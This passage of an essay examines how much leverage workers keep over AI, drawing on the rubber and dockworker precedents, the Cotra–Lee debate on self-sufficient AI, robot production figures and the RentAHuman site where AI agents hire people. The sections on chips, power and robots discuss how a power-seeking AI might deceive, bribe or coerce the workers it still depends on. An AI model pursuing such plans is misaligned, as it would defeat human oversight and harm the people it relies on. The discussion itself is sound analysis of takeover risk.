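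The plants also outlasted the war, whereas a stockpile would have run down. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) reports that the government sold most of them to private companies between 1946 and 1955, and that by the mid-1950s Americans used natural and synthetic rubber in almost equal amounts. Natural rubber kept the uses that synthetic was poorly suited to. Synthetic heats up more when it flexes, so it can't be used for aircraft tyres and many heavy lorry tyres. When the Korean War began in 1950, the United States rushed to buy natural rubber again, even though the government still owned a large synthetic industry.

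This history has two lessons for a group thinking of withholding its work from an AI company. A refusal does the most harm the first time, because the buyer keeps whatever it builds in response and can replace the supplier much faster the next time. The supplier's lasting position depends on what the substitute does badly. In 1942, American experts predicted that only 10% of the rubber in finished products would have to be natural, but the actual figure at the end of the war was about 30%.

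### What West Coast dockworkers sold in 1960

The rubber growers could not bargain because an army had taken their plantations. But dockworkers on the Pacific coast of the United States bargained while ships still needed large gangs of men to load cargo by hand.

Longshoremen on the US West Coast were well placed to stop work. After a long strike in 1934, an arbitration board set common terms for the whole coast. From 1938 a single union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), represented nearly all the coast's longshoremen. Employers therefore could not easily divert ships to a port with a weaker union.

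Between strikes, the union could block new methods through work rules, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). The rules limited loads of many kinds of cargo to 2,100 pounds. If goods arrived on a pallet, longshoremen had to unload them onto the pier and put them on another pallet before loading the ship. Each hatch customarily had eight men, four of whom worked while four rested. Under these rules, employers saved little by using machines that could lift more or needed fewer workers.

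Employers offered to share the gains if the union gave up the rules. After a one-year trial with a $1.5 million fund, the two sides signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement on 18 October 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) ended the repeated handling of pallets and kept the weight rule only for loads that men built by hand in the old way. It set a minimum of four men in the hold, plus two for unloading by hand or four for loading by hand. If the two sides could not agree how many men a new method needed, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator decided.

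The union also promised that its members would keep working during disputes, except over genuine dangers to health or safety. A stoppage that broke the agreement could reduce what the employers paid by up to $13,650 a day. The union could still strike when the contract ran out in 1966, but it had given up most of its power to obstruct work until then.

In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, which brought the fund to $29 million. Fully registered workers got guaranteed minimum weekly pay, money for early retirement, a lump sum at normal retirement, and extra death and disability benefits. Employers could not use higher productivity as a reason to lay them off. But the pay guarantee applied only when new methods reduced the hours available, so it gave no protection in a recession. If the fund ran short, the benefits shrank in proportion.

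The fund comes to less than $1,800 for each of the roughly 16,400 people the union represented on the coast in 1958. Fewer people than that shared it, because the agreement covered only workers who were already fully registered. Probationary workers got nothing, and neither did anyone who might have found work on the docks later.

That last group lost the most. The workforce fell 31%, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, as containers spread and each worker handled far more cargo. The union and employers managed the decline largely by restricting recruitment, so most of the people who went without jobs had never worked on the docks. Those with dock jobs did well. The Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*, a report on the union's 2002 contract, credits the bargain with a dramatic rise in longshore wages and says that containers eliminated thousands of union jobs.

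### The container strike of 1971

Productivity rose fastest in the late 1960s, after the union had set its price. Containers also let warehouse workers, many of them in a rival union, the Teamsters, pack and unpack cargo away from the ships. On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 longshoremen began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. A 1974 supplement to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* records that the strike closed the ports for 134 days in all, interrupted when a federal court ordered the men back to work for 80 days.

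The settlement of February 1972 guaranteed fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week and, this time, guaranteed probationary workers 18 hours' pay. Employers capped their yearly liability for the guarantee at $5.2 million. They also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a long ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port, and the money went towards the guarantee.

The federal government undid much of this. The Pay Board, which policed President Nixon's wage controls, cut the first-year rise from 72 cents an hour to 42. The union suggested that employers set aside the other 30 cents until the controls ended, but the board forbade it. In May 1972 a federal judge struck down the container tax after freight companies that employed Teamsters complained. Another ruling in June took away more of the union's claim to container work.

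The union recovered the lost wages in 1974. Wage controls expired on 30 April, and longshoremen stopped work the next day. Employers had argued that the existing contract did not oblige them to reopen the question of pay, but within a week they agreed to a rise of 30 cents, the amount the Pay Board had cut.

The union made a similar trade in 2002, when employers wanted to replace the clerks who tracked containers. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* reports that at least 400 clerks were to lose their posts but every unionised dockworker was guaranteed a job until retirement. However, a union can't easily withdraw permission to automate once it has given it. In the talks after the COVID-19 pandemic, the ILWU had less success in offsetting its earlier concessions on automation, according to S&P Global.

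### The East and Gulf Coast dispute

A different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts and has tried to keep the most advanced machines out altogether. In October 2024 its members walked out for three days, their first coastwide strike since 1977. Fortune (2025) reports that they returned to work after employers promised a 62% raise over six years, which takes top hourly pay from $39 to $63. The two sides had not agreed on automation, and talks broke down over it in November.

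The union initially said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation for any port work, according to The Maritime Executive. President Biden helped the union by declining to seek a court order against the strike, and President-elect Trump helped by publicly backing it against automation in December. The two sides reached a deal a week before the January deadline. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) reported that nearly 99% of voting members approved it, and the contract runs until 30 September 2030.

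According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, employers still may not install equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". If the union and employers cannot agree on a new technology, an arbitrator decides. Employers can keep adding semi-automated cranes, which do part of their work without human input, but they must create one job for each such crane, including those already in use. Even with the added jobs, these cranes need less labour than conventional ones. In New Jersey the new jobs are in maintenance, so a displaced operator would need different skills to fill one.

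Members also get more from the container royalty, a payment per ton that the union negotiated in 1960 to compensate for work that containers would eliminate. Employers later set a tonnage limit and kept half of the royalty above it. The new contract pays the full royalty on all tonnage. The claim has thus lasted more than sixty years, though employers had reduced it, and the union restored it in full in the same round of talks in which it showed that it could still close the ports.

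Labor Notes, which generally sides with workers, reports that employers want automated equipment partly to blunt the effect of strikes. Each successful strike strengthens that motive, a drawback similar to the one in the rubber case. On the East Coast, the contract limits how far employers can automate until 2030. The union will then have to win the ban again with whatever leverage it has left.

### What kept the payments coming

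Pensions are the best test of whether workers' claims can outlast their leverage, because retired dockworkers cannot strike. The union and employers set up the West Coast plan in 1951 with this problem in mind. Employers were to pay in for ten years, after which the fund was supposed to hold enough to pay a basic pension for life to everyone who had retired by June 1961, even if nobody renewed the plan.

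The plan still operates. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) reports that the plan paid $39.1 million a month to 9,392 people in 2024, or about $4,160 each, entirely from employers' contributions. A weekly pay guarantee also remains in place. The association represents the employers and has an interest in making them look generous, but there is no evidence that the payments aren't being made.

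These claims were enforceable because they were in writing and a standing arbitrator could rule on disputes, backed by courts that could make a company pay. The union and employers also ran the fund jointly, so a shipping company could not simply keep the money.

But working members also kept bargaining for the retired. The 1972 settlement raised the pensions of people who had already left the docks, and the plan has been fully funded only since 2019. Containers made most dockworkers unnecessary, but a great deal of trade still depended on the few who remained. Full-time members earned $243,000 on average in 2024, which suggests that they kept their leverage. The dock agreements are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that paper claims can last without leverage behind them, since for most of that history working members could stop the ships.

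The government was an unreliable ally too. Its courts and labour law made the agreements binding, but it also ordered strikers back to work, cut their pay rise and struck down the container tax. The tax fell because it harmed a third party that could go to court. Other businesses and workers could bring similar complaints against a deal in which one group of experts reserved AI work for itself.

### When the substitute is general-purpose AI

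Cranes replaced longshoremen but not judges, arbitrators, police officers or voters. A shipping company that defied an arbitrator in 1965 would have faced officials whose income and authority did not depend on shipping. Such independence is less certain with AI that can do most kinds of work. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies, the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues, may be slow to enforce an old promise against those companies. By then it may also be too weak to enforce the promise, which is the commitment problem that Mohseni analyses.

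AI companies also need courts to collect debts, protect patents and hold suppliers to contracts, especially against one another. A legal system that let companies ignore their pension obligations would also put AI companies' own property at risk. I think this argument has some weight, but the container tax shows that courts can protect property in general while cancelling one group's claim.

 

How safe a claim is also depends on its form. Money that a company has already paid into an independent fund is safer than a promise of yearly payments, because nobody has to extract it again from a stronger opponent. The fund still depends on a functioning state, since its shares, bonds and bank deposits are worth something only while courts recognise who owns them. A ban on a machine is less safe than either kind of payment, because someone has to inspect workplaces and punish violations, and the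 company has a reason to break the ban every day that it lasts.

Dockworkers also had the advantage of a union with a register of members and a contract with nearly every employer on the coast, so both sides knew who would give up what and who would be paid. Most people whose writing trained a model, or whose occupation a future model will take over, have neither. Even if they had both, a bargain like the one in 1960 would pay people already on the register and leave out those who had yet to find their first job.

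## Keeping the machines running: chips, power and robots

AI depends on people to build, power and repair the computers that run it, much as shipping depended on dockworkers, who had power because ships could not be loaded without them. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) lists what AI systems would have to take over before they could do without this human labor. They would need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, put up buildings to house the chips and build power sources to run them. Even if they never expanded, they would have to maintain the existing infrastructure.

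Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that no major sector of the economy could produce anything today without people. Tractors and harvesters have made farming far more productive since the Middle Ages, but if people stopped working on farms, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve.

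### From the mine to the server rack

The early steps in the chain need people in many scattered places. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee argued over how soon machines could replace these workers. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and self-driving cars, cited miners, loggers, and technicians who climb telephone poles or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect fibre-optic cables.

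People also run the power stations. AI Impacts adds that countless parts of the grid can break and other people have to make the replacements. Machines now do some of the building work. According to eWeek's *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*, ten converted construction machines drive nearly 1,000 steel piles a day at a solar site in Louisiana. The site will help power Hyperion, a data centre Meta is building. These robots do one repetitive job inside a marked-off area, which is far easier than repairing a power line after a storm.

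Chip plants are already highly automated, yet they employ more and more people. Epoch AI explains that most companies that design AI chips send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC instead of trying to reproduce its know-how. Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* reports that each TSMC plant has between 2,000 and 5,000 machines, too many for people to coordinate, so the company uses AI to manage them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, only the equipment engineers had to be on site. But TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* reports that the company expected to have more than 100,000 employees by the end of 2026. It was short of workers and losing many of those it had, so it raised salaries, but it also relied more on robots and AI to reduce its need for workers.

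Data centres employ few people for their cost. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis by the firm DCGeeks, which found that AI data centres typically employ between 15 and 300 people. Large, efficient ones create about one permanent job for every US$33 million invested. Hyperion, at US$50 billion, is expected to have 1,000 permanent jobs, about a third fewer than that ratio implies. For a planned site in Queensland, Australia, the ratio implies about 700 jobs, while the site's backers promise 1,400. (Backers want local support, so they have a reason to give a high number.)

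If a few hundred technicians stopped work, they could therefore put billions of dollars of equipment at risk. The damage would build up slowly, though, because servers keep running until something fails. Meta is also looking for a substitute for technicians. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes trials in which robots swap network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware. According to Techstrong.it, the robots still need human supervision, and their speed and battery life limit what they can do.

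### Would AI doom itself without people?

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. Power stations would soon lack operators and spare parts. The graphics processors that run most AI systems last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step depends on a few firms in different parts of the world. Much of what their engineers know has never been written down, and new engineers learn it by working beside experienced ones.

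AI Impacts grants that the AI might work out how to do all this by itself, but argues that it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. If it tested them first, people would probably notice, because a chip factory is much harder to hide than a hostile goal.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI would not have to test its skills in secret if companies were paying it to run chip plants and power stations. People would notice the tests but would probably see them as progress. A commenter on the AI Impacts post argues that it overstates the obstacles because it doesn't seriously explore how an AI would try to get around them. The commenter agrees that an AI trying to take power would need people for some time, but thinks the interesting question is how long.

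Dependence on people gives an AI with long-term goals a reason not to kill everyone yet, but no reason to do what people tell it. To bargain with it, people would have to threaten to stop working, since they could not use their own extinction as a threat. An AI could try to prevent them from stopping by paying, deceiving or coercing them. As Planned Obsolescence notes, AI systems could plausibly take control of the world and keep it while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

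AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult, since the AI would need the cooperation of skilled people across the world. This is a good point about the present supply chain, but it becomes less reassuring as fewer people are needed or as their work requires less skill.

### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

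Cotra's forecast depends on companies installing capable AI, with enough robots, in mines, factories and power stations. If people still maintained the power stations, an AI capable of that work might not build the necessary robots in time after everyone died. She expects companies to automate quickly because they want to produce more AI at lower cost. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough.

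Lee's doubts come from watching robots spread slowly even after they seemed to work. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunches at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins slowed it down. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but Lee expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless.

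Lee doesn't think anyone is close to building a humanoid robot that can do what a person can do. After the first one, he estimates it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable ones.

### Hands, durability and repair

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI could make robots useful without much change to their bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious obstacle too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just enough force to hold it. Dancing is easier for a robot than this, though it looks harder, because it mostly involves balance and large movements.

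Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised the roboticist Rodney Brooks as arguing that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a hand feels. Without those recordings, they would lack the data to teach a robot fine touch. Others reply that robots could compensate with different sensors, much as some self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of cameras.

Cotra asks whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the problem would be cost, which mass production might solve. Her forecast would look less plausible if nobody could build one at any price. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs.

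Durability may matter more. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries on its own. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is poor value, even if it works well between repairs. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a researcher's year inside a robotics lab. Early on, the lab's humanoid broke, and an engineer estimated that the repair would take at least ten hours of continuous work. Repairs often took several people from a few days to two weeks, and even experienced engineers sometimes made mistakes that forced them to start again. When a four-legged robot lost its connection to its control system, engineers laughed and said there were thirty possible causes.

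An experimental robot will break more often than a commercial one, so one lab's results can't settle how reliable factory robots are. But Wang (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited*, also lists poor hardware endurance among the obstacles to using humanoids at scale. For now, new robots add to people's repair work. AI would need those people until robots could repair one another.

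### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Only a few people in Taiwan may know that a particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a fault, and the textbooks wouldn't cover that. Such tacit knowledge, or skill that people have never put into words, matters in many other industries too.

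Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on what these workers do, so AI might already have learned much of it by the time it was otherwise self-sufficient. Cotra adds that AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first reply depends on workers continuing to demonstrate their skills, which lets them bargain until the AI has learned enough. Her second reply leaves people with less leverage, because an AI that could learn the job without them would not need their consent. But learning by trial and error takes time and ruins chips, so even if the AI eventually succeeded, the workers' refusal could cause large losses in the meantime.

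Both replies also depend on companies wanting to automate the plants. Collier thought the incentive obvious, given the demand for AI chips and the shortage of trained workers outside Taiwan. Lee was less sure, because automating a plant saves wages but adds few chips if the machines already limit output. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more plants, because AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity and TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. TSMC's labour shortage supports Collier's point about workers, but it doesn't show that robots could do those workers' jobs.

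### The last 1% of the work

A specialised machine can often do most of a job more cheaply than a humanoid robot can. A fixed robot arm can assemble parts if a person brings them, and a driverless lorry still needs someone to unload it. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest.

Industrial robots already far outnumber humanoids. Companies installed about 542,000 of them in 2024, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). About 2 million are in use in China's factories alone, according to the International Federation of Robotics' press release *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

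The remaining 1% can still require a lot of people, because the tasks are in different places. If a mine in Chile occasionally needs human hands, someone has to be there. Cotra asked whether a thousand people might be enough to sustain a population of AI systems that already had millions of robots. Lee said no and first guessed tens of millions, though he later said he didn't know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions.

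Collier also argued that a chip plant is valuable enough for someone to train an AI specially for it, but that AI depends on thousands of minor components whose makers would gain much less from training one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs together, much as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code at around the same time after training on a broad range of text. The two forecasts perhaps differ most on whether physical work will follow that pattern, and the evidence from robots so far doesn't settle the question.

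Cotra also allows for a route that mostly avoids humanoid robots. AI far more intelligent than any person might direct laboratory research and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks such a different technology could take decades to develop. Neither gave a separate probability for this route, so it is hard to tell how much Cotra's ten-year forecast depends on it.

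### How many humanoid robots are at work

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies make. The International Federation of Robotics, which compiles figures from suppliers and national industry associations, leaves out consumer and military models. Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026) reports a broader count by the research firm Omdia, and Wang reports an estimate of total production by another firm, Interact Analysis. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026, and WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives figures for the same period from the firm Smart Analytics Global. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a claim by a Chinese industry alliance.

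| Period | Humanoid robots | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 7,000 | Sales for industrial and professional service use | The Business Times |
| 2025 | about 13,000 | Worldwide shipments | Ngo |
| 2025 | over 20,000 | Worldwide production | Wang |
| First half of 2026 | about 19,100 | Worldwide shipments | WAM |
| First half of 2026 | over 22,000 | Worldwide shipments | Counterpoint Research |
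| First half of 2026 | over 30,000 | Shipments by Chinese makers alone | ChinaTechNews |

Different definitions explain some of the gaps. All About Industries' *Humanoid robots the first steps in the factory* (2026) warns that some figures may also include orders that makers will fill in later years. Still, both research firms that compared the first half of 2026 with a year earlier found shipments had more than tripled.

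Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10% of the humanoid robots made in 2025, or roughly 2,000, went into real-world use, mostly in small trials. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, said carmakers had only single or double digits of humanoids in their plants. Many other buyers were research institutions or companies using the robots to collect training data.

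According to Counterpoint, 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection. Smart Analytics Global instead puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. Part of the difference may come from what counts as commercial, since hiring out dancing robots could be classed as either commercial use or entertainment. Bieller's account fits Counterpoint's lower figure better.

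Makers' targets are a poor guide to how many humanoid robots they will ship. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Tesla planned to make 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. But if Chinese makers shipped more than 97% of the 19,100 robots that Smart Analytics Global counted in the first half of 2026, all other makers combined shipped fewer than 600. Independent forecasts, by contrast, have been too low. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast 38,000 shipments in 2030, but Counterpoint now expects more than 50,000 in 2026.

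ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* reports that an American company, Hyperscale Data, plans to bring 143 humanoid robots from the Chinese maker Agibot to its data centre in Michigan at a cost of $13.4 million, or about $94,000 each. The robots are meant to gather data and learn alongside people as well as help run the site. Before repairs and electricity, each would cost about $9,400 a year if it lasted ten years, or the full $94,000 if it lasted only one.

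### How fast the numbers could grow

Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 robots in the first year. If they double output every year, they reach about 10 million a year after ten years, because ten doublings multiply output by 1,024. If they double it every eighteen months, the same growth takes fifteen years.

| Years from start | Robots made a year, doubling yearly | Robots made a year, doubling every 18 months |
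|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 6 | 640,000 | 160,000 |
| 9 | 5.1 million | 640,000 |
| 10 | 10.2 million | 1.0 million |
| 15 | 328 million | 10.2 million |

After ten years, the slower rate gives only a tenth as many robots. Two forecasters who differ only by six months on the doubling time can therefore differ by years on the date of self-sufficiency.

The number in service also depends on how long each robot works. If production doubles every year and each robot lasts one year, about 10 million are in service at the end of the tenth year, all made that year. If they last ten years, the number is about 20 million. The difference is only twofold because rapid growth keeps most of the fleet new. If each robot wore out in a week and couldn't be repaired, like Lee's, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time.

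Once robot production stops growing, a short working life matters much more. Factories making 10 million robots a year could eventually keep 100 million in service if each lasted ten years, but only 10 million if each lasted one year. In the one-year case, every new robot would replace a worn-out one, so the fleet would not grow.

Robot shipments would pass 10 million a year in 2034 if they doubled every year from the 50,000 that Counterpoint expects in 2026, and in about 2038 if they doubled every eighteen months. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, which from the same starting point means doubling about every fourteen months, between the two rates above. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature designs, based on the most comparable past cases, but leaves open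 whether those cases are too optimistic a guide for robots.

Epoch AI also found that manufacturers can currently build only about 500,000 humanoids a year because of the limited supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. If production doubled every year from 50,000, it would reach that limit before the end of 2030. Manufacturers could build more reducer factories, but new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

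Lee accepts that production follows a fairly predictable curve once it starts to grow, but he doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough to start that curve. Robots that can't do practical work wouldn't help run a power station, however many were built. Wang also reports a much slower forecast for useful robots, with large-scale commercial growth only after 2032 and shipments for real-world work passing 700,000 a year by 2035.

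### How leverage shrinks before it reaches zero

Cotra's best guess is that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, estimate how many people could die without affecting the AI systems, and track how many people AI still needs over time.

That number could remain large while people's leverage falls. In her newsletter, Cotra describes three stages in the automation of a sector. Machines reach adequacy when they can produce some output without people, however slowly. They reach parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if people left, as in computer chess, where a human partner only slows the computer down.

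Even adequate machines would weaken a strike in AI production, because a complete walkout would no longer stop everything and the owners could wait longer before giving in. In Mohseni's model, an AI that was 75% independent of people and placed no value on human welfare would concede at most a quarter of its output, even though losing its human workers would still harm it seriously.

People can also become easier to replace before robots can do their work. Cotra suggests that AI might direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, so that it needed their physical labor but not their expertise. (AI agents already hire people for errands.) Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots could do the same work at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. A strike would be weak unless almost everyone joined, because anyone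 willing to wear the earpiece could replace a striker within hours.

Remote control has a similar effect. Wang expects the first commercial humanoids to include some that people operate remotely, partly to take advantage of lower wages elsewhere. A data-centre technician in Ohio could then lose the job to someone operating a robot from another country. AI would need as many people as before, but the technician would have less leverage.

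The case of the West Coast dockworkers suggests the opposite. The few who remained could still close the ports, but employers could not easily give their work to anyone else. Cotra worries that if AI needs only a few thousand or a few hundred people, an AI trying to take power would have to bribe, persuade or coerce only that small group. AI Impacts' reassurance that AI would need people all over the world would then no longer apply.

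Unreliable robots might also be enough to replace the last few thousand people. Lee points out that if AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Replacing all thousand every week would take 52,000 robots a year, about as many humanoids as Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship in 2026. That would be enough robots, although today's models can't do the work.

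Cotra's count would therefore be more useful if it also included how long each group would take to replace. A thousand equipment engineers could stop chip production for a long time because their replacements would need years of training, but the same number of people carrying boxes under an AI's direction might not stop it for a day.

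## People hired by AI agents for physical errands

AI agents, programs that can send messages and spend money without a person approving each step, can already hire people for physical errands. In February 2026 Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where agents find and pay people to do this work. According to Semafor, early requests included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. Liteplo has said that bots need people, which is true for physical errands, but so many people signed up that an agent rarely needs any particular person.

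### How an agent hires someone

*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how AI agents hire people on RentAHuman. A developer first connects an agent to the site through an interface that lets it search profiles and place orders directly. Each profile lists a person's location, skills and hourly rate. The agent can message a suitable person or, if nobody stands out, post a task (the site calls it a bounty) and choose among the applicants.

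RentAHuman holds the agent's money during the work. The worker sends proof, typically a photo stamped with a time or place. Once the agent accepts it, the site takes a cut and releases the rest in cryptocurrency, through the payment company Stripe, or as credit. People can post tasks too, and the site's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, now invites them to.

### Sign-ups, tasks and paid work

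The number of sign-ups is large but hard to check. NDTV Profit's *AI Hiring Humans* (2026) reported 176,641 within a week of launch, and the homepage now claims more than 787,000 profiles. But when the site claimed 73,000 people, Wilkins could see only 83 profiles (*New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*). Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reported that 13% of users had connected a digital wallet, which they then needed to get paid.

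Press reports in February put the number of tasks at about 11,000, which was probably a misunderstanding. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on 20 February and found 303. Those listings had room for 12,049 workers, the same number that the homepage gave that day as "total bounties", so the homepage was apparently counting places for workers. A single listing could offer 500 places, for example to people who would follow a social media account for $1 each.

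By then, the site claimed 539,000 sign-ups, about 45 for every place and nearly 1,800 for every listing. Sign-ups had tripled in two weeks, while the number of places had risen by less than a tenth.

The number of completed jobs is even harder to establish. In March Tani put it at more than 5,500, but that is the company's own figure, and the public listings give it little support. Of the 37 listings that the site marked as completed in February, 35 showed no place filled. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting totals for filled places, but even the highest, 295, is under 3% of the places on offer. Tani could still be right, because agents can book people without a public listing and her count came about three weeks later.

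The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. At first no agent contacted him, although he asked for only $5 an hour. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, but heard nothing back. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

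Landes describes a similar failure in San Francisco, where a $40 offer to collect a parcel attracted 30 applicants, but the parcel had still not been collected two days later. Some errands did get done. Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when it was running low.

### Who posted the tasks

About a third of the February listings, 99 of 303, came through the interfaces for software, and the other 204 came through the website. The number of tasks that came from agents can't be determined from these counts, because a person can use the software interfaces and an agent can use the website through a browser. The busiest account on the interface for agents posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests that some of the posting was automatic. After launch week, the share from software interfaces fell to 24%.

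*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. It excludes promotional posts, offers of services and listings without a task, which leaves 779. The requester was labeled as human in 676 of these, as an agent or bot in 72, and as "other" in 31. The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 names.

The labels are too unreliable to establish that the agents' share fell from a third to under a tenth. In February the site itself labeled 300 of the 303 listings "human", including all 99 that came through software interfaces. Most tasks probably came from people, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate.

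Some requesters clearly wanted mainly publicity, though nobody has counted how many. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an early offer of $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. Landes found that sign-holding was a contest in which three people got paid and the rest worked for free. Rogers found that start-up founders were closely directing supposedly independent agents to promote their companies. So fewer agents need errands done for their own work than the number of listings suggests.

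### Needing someone, but nobody in particular

An agent that wants a parcel collected depends on people, because it can't walk to the post office. But if 30 people apply and one of them refuses, it has 29 others to choose from. It is stuck only if all 30 refuse and nobody else comes forward. (The San Francisco parcel did stay put, but people had offered to fetch it, so the failure gave them no leverage.)

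Competition also pushes down pay, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the least that people would accept for an errand is spread evenly between $5 and $50, and the agent hires whoever asks for the least. The cheapest person can ask for slightly less than the second-cheapest would accept. That amount is the price ceiling, with another person as the substitute instead of a machine. If n people compete, it averages

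5 + 45 × 2 / (n + 1) dollars.

| People competing | Average pay |
|---|---|
| 2 | $35 |
| 5 | $20 |
| 10 | $13 |
| 29 | $8 |
| 45 | $7 |

The last two rows use real numbers of competitors. The median February listing had 29 applications, and there were 45 sign-ups for each place. With 45 people competing, pay is only $2 above the least anyone could accept, and it would be the same if the errand were worth $500 to the agent's owner.

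Posted pay on RentAHuman has not fallen that far. The median in February was $25 per worker, although more than a third of listings offered under $10. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026) found people asking for about $25 to $70 an hour. Most requesters set a fixed price before anyone applies, which makes it harder for applicants to underbid one another.

Requesters can also use the surplus of applicants to get work done before they hire anyone. When Mehta and Deshkumar tested this with one small job, one of them followed an Instagram page as the listing asked and sent a screenshot with the application, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. In May, 31% of the tasks that YeckehZaare examined required proof of identity, and 19% required work, evidence or availability on several occasions. Lowering their prices doesn't help workers much when there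 is too little work, as Rogers found when charging $5 an hour.

### What would raise pay

Anything that reduces the number of competitors raises pay, including a licence requirement or the need for a rare skill. If an errand required a licensed electrician and only two were available, pay in the example would be $35 instead of $7, even before allowing for the higher rates electricians expect.

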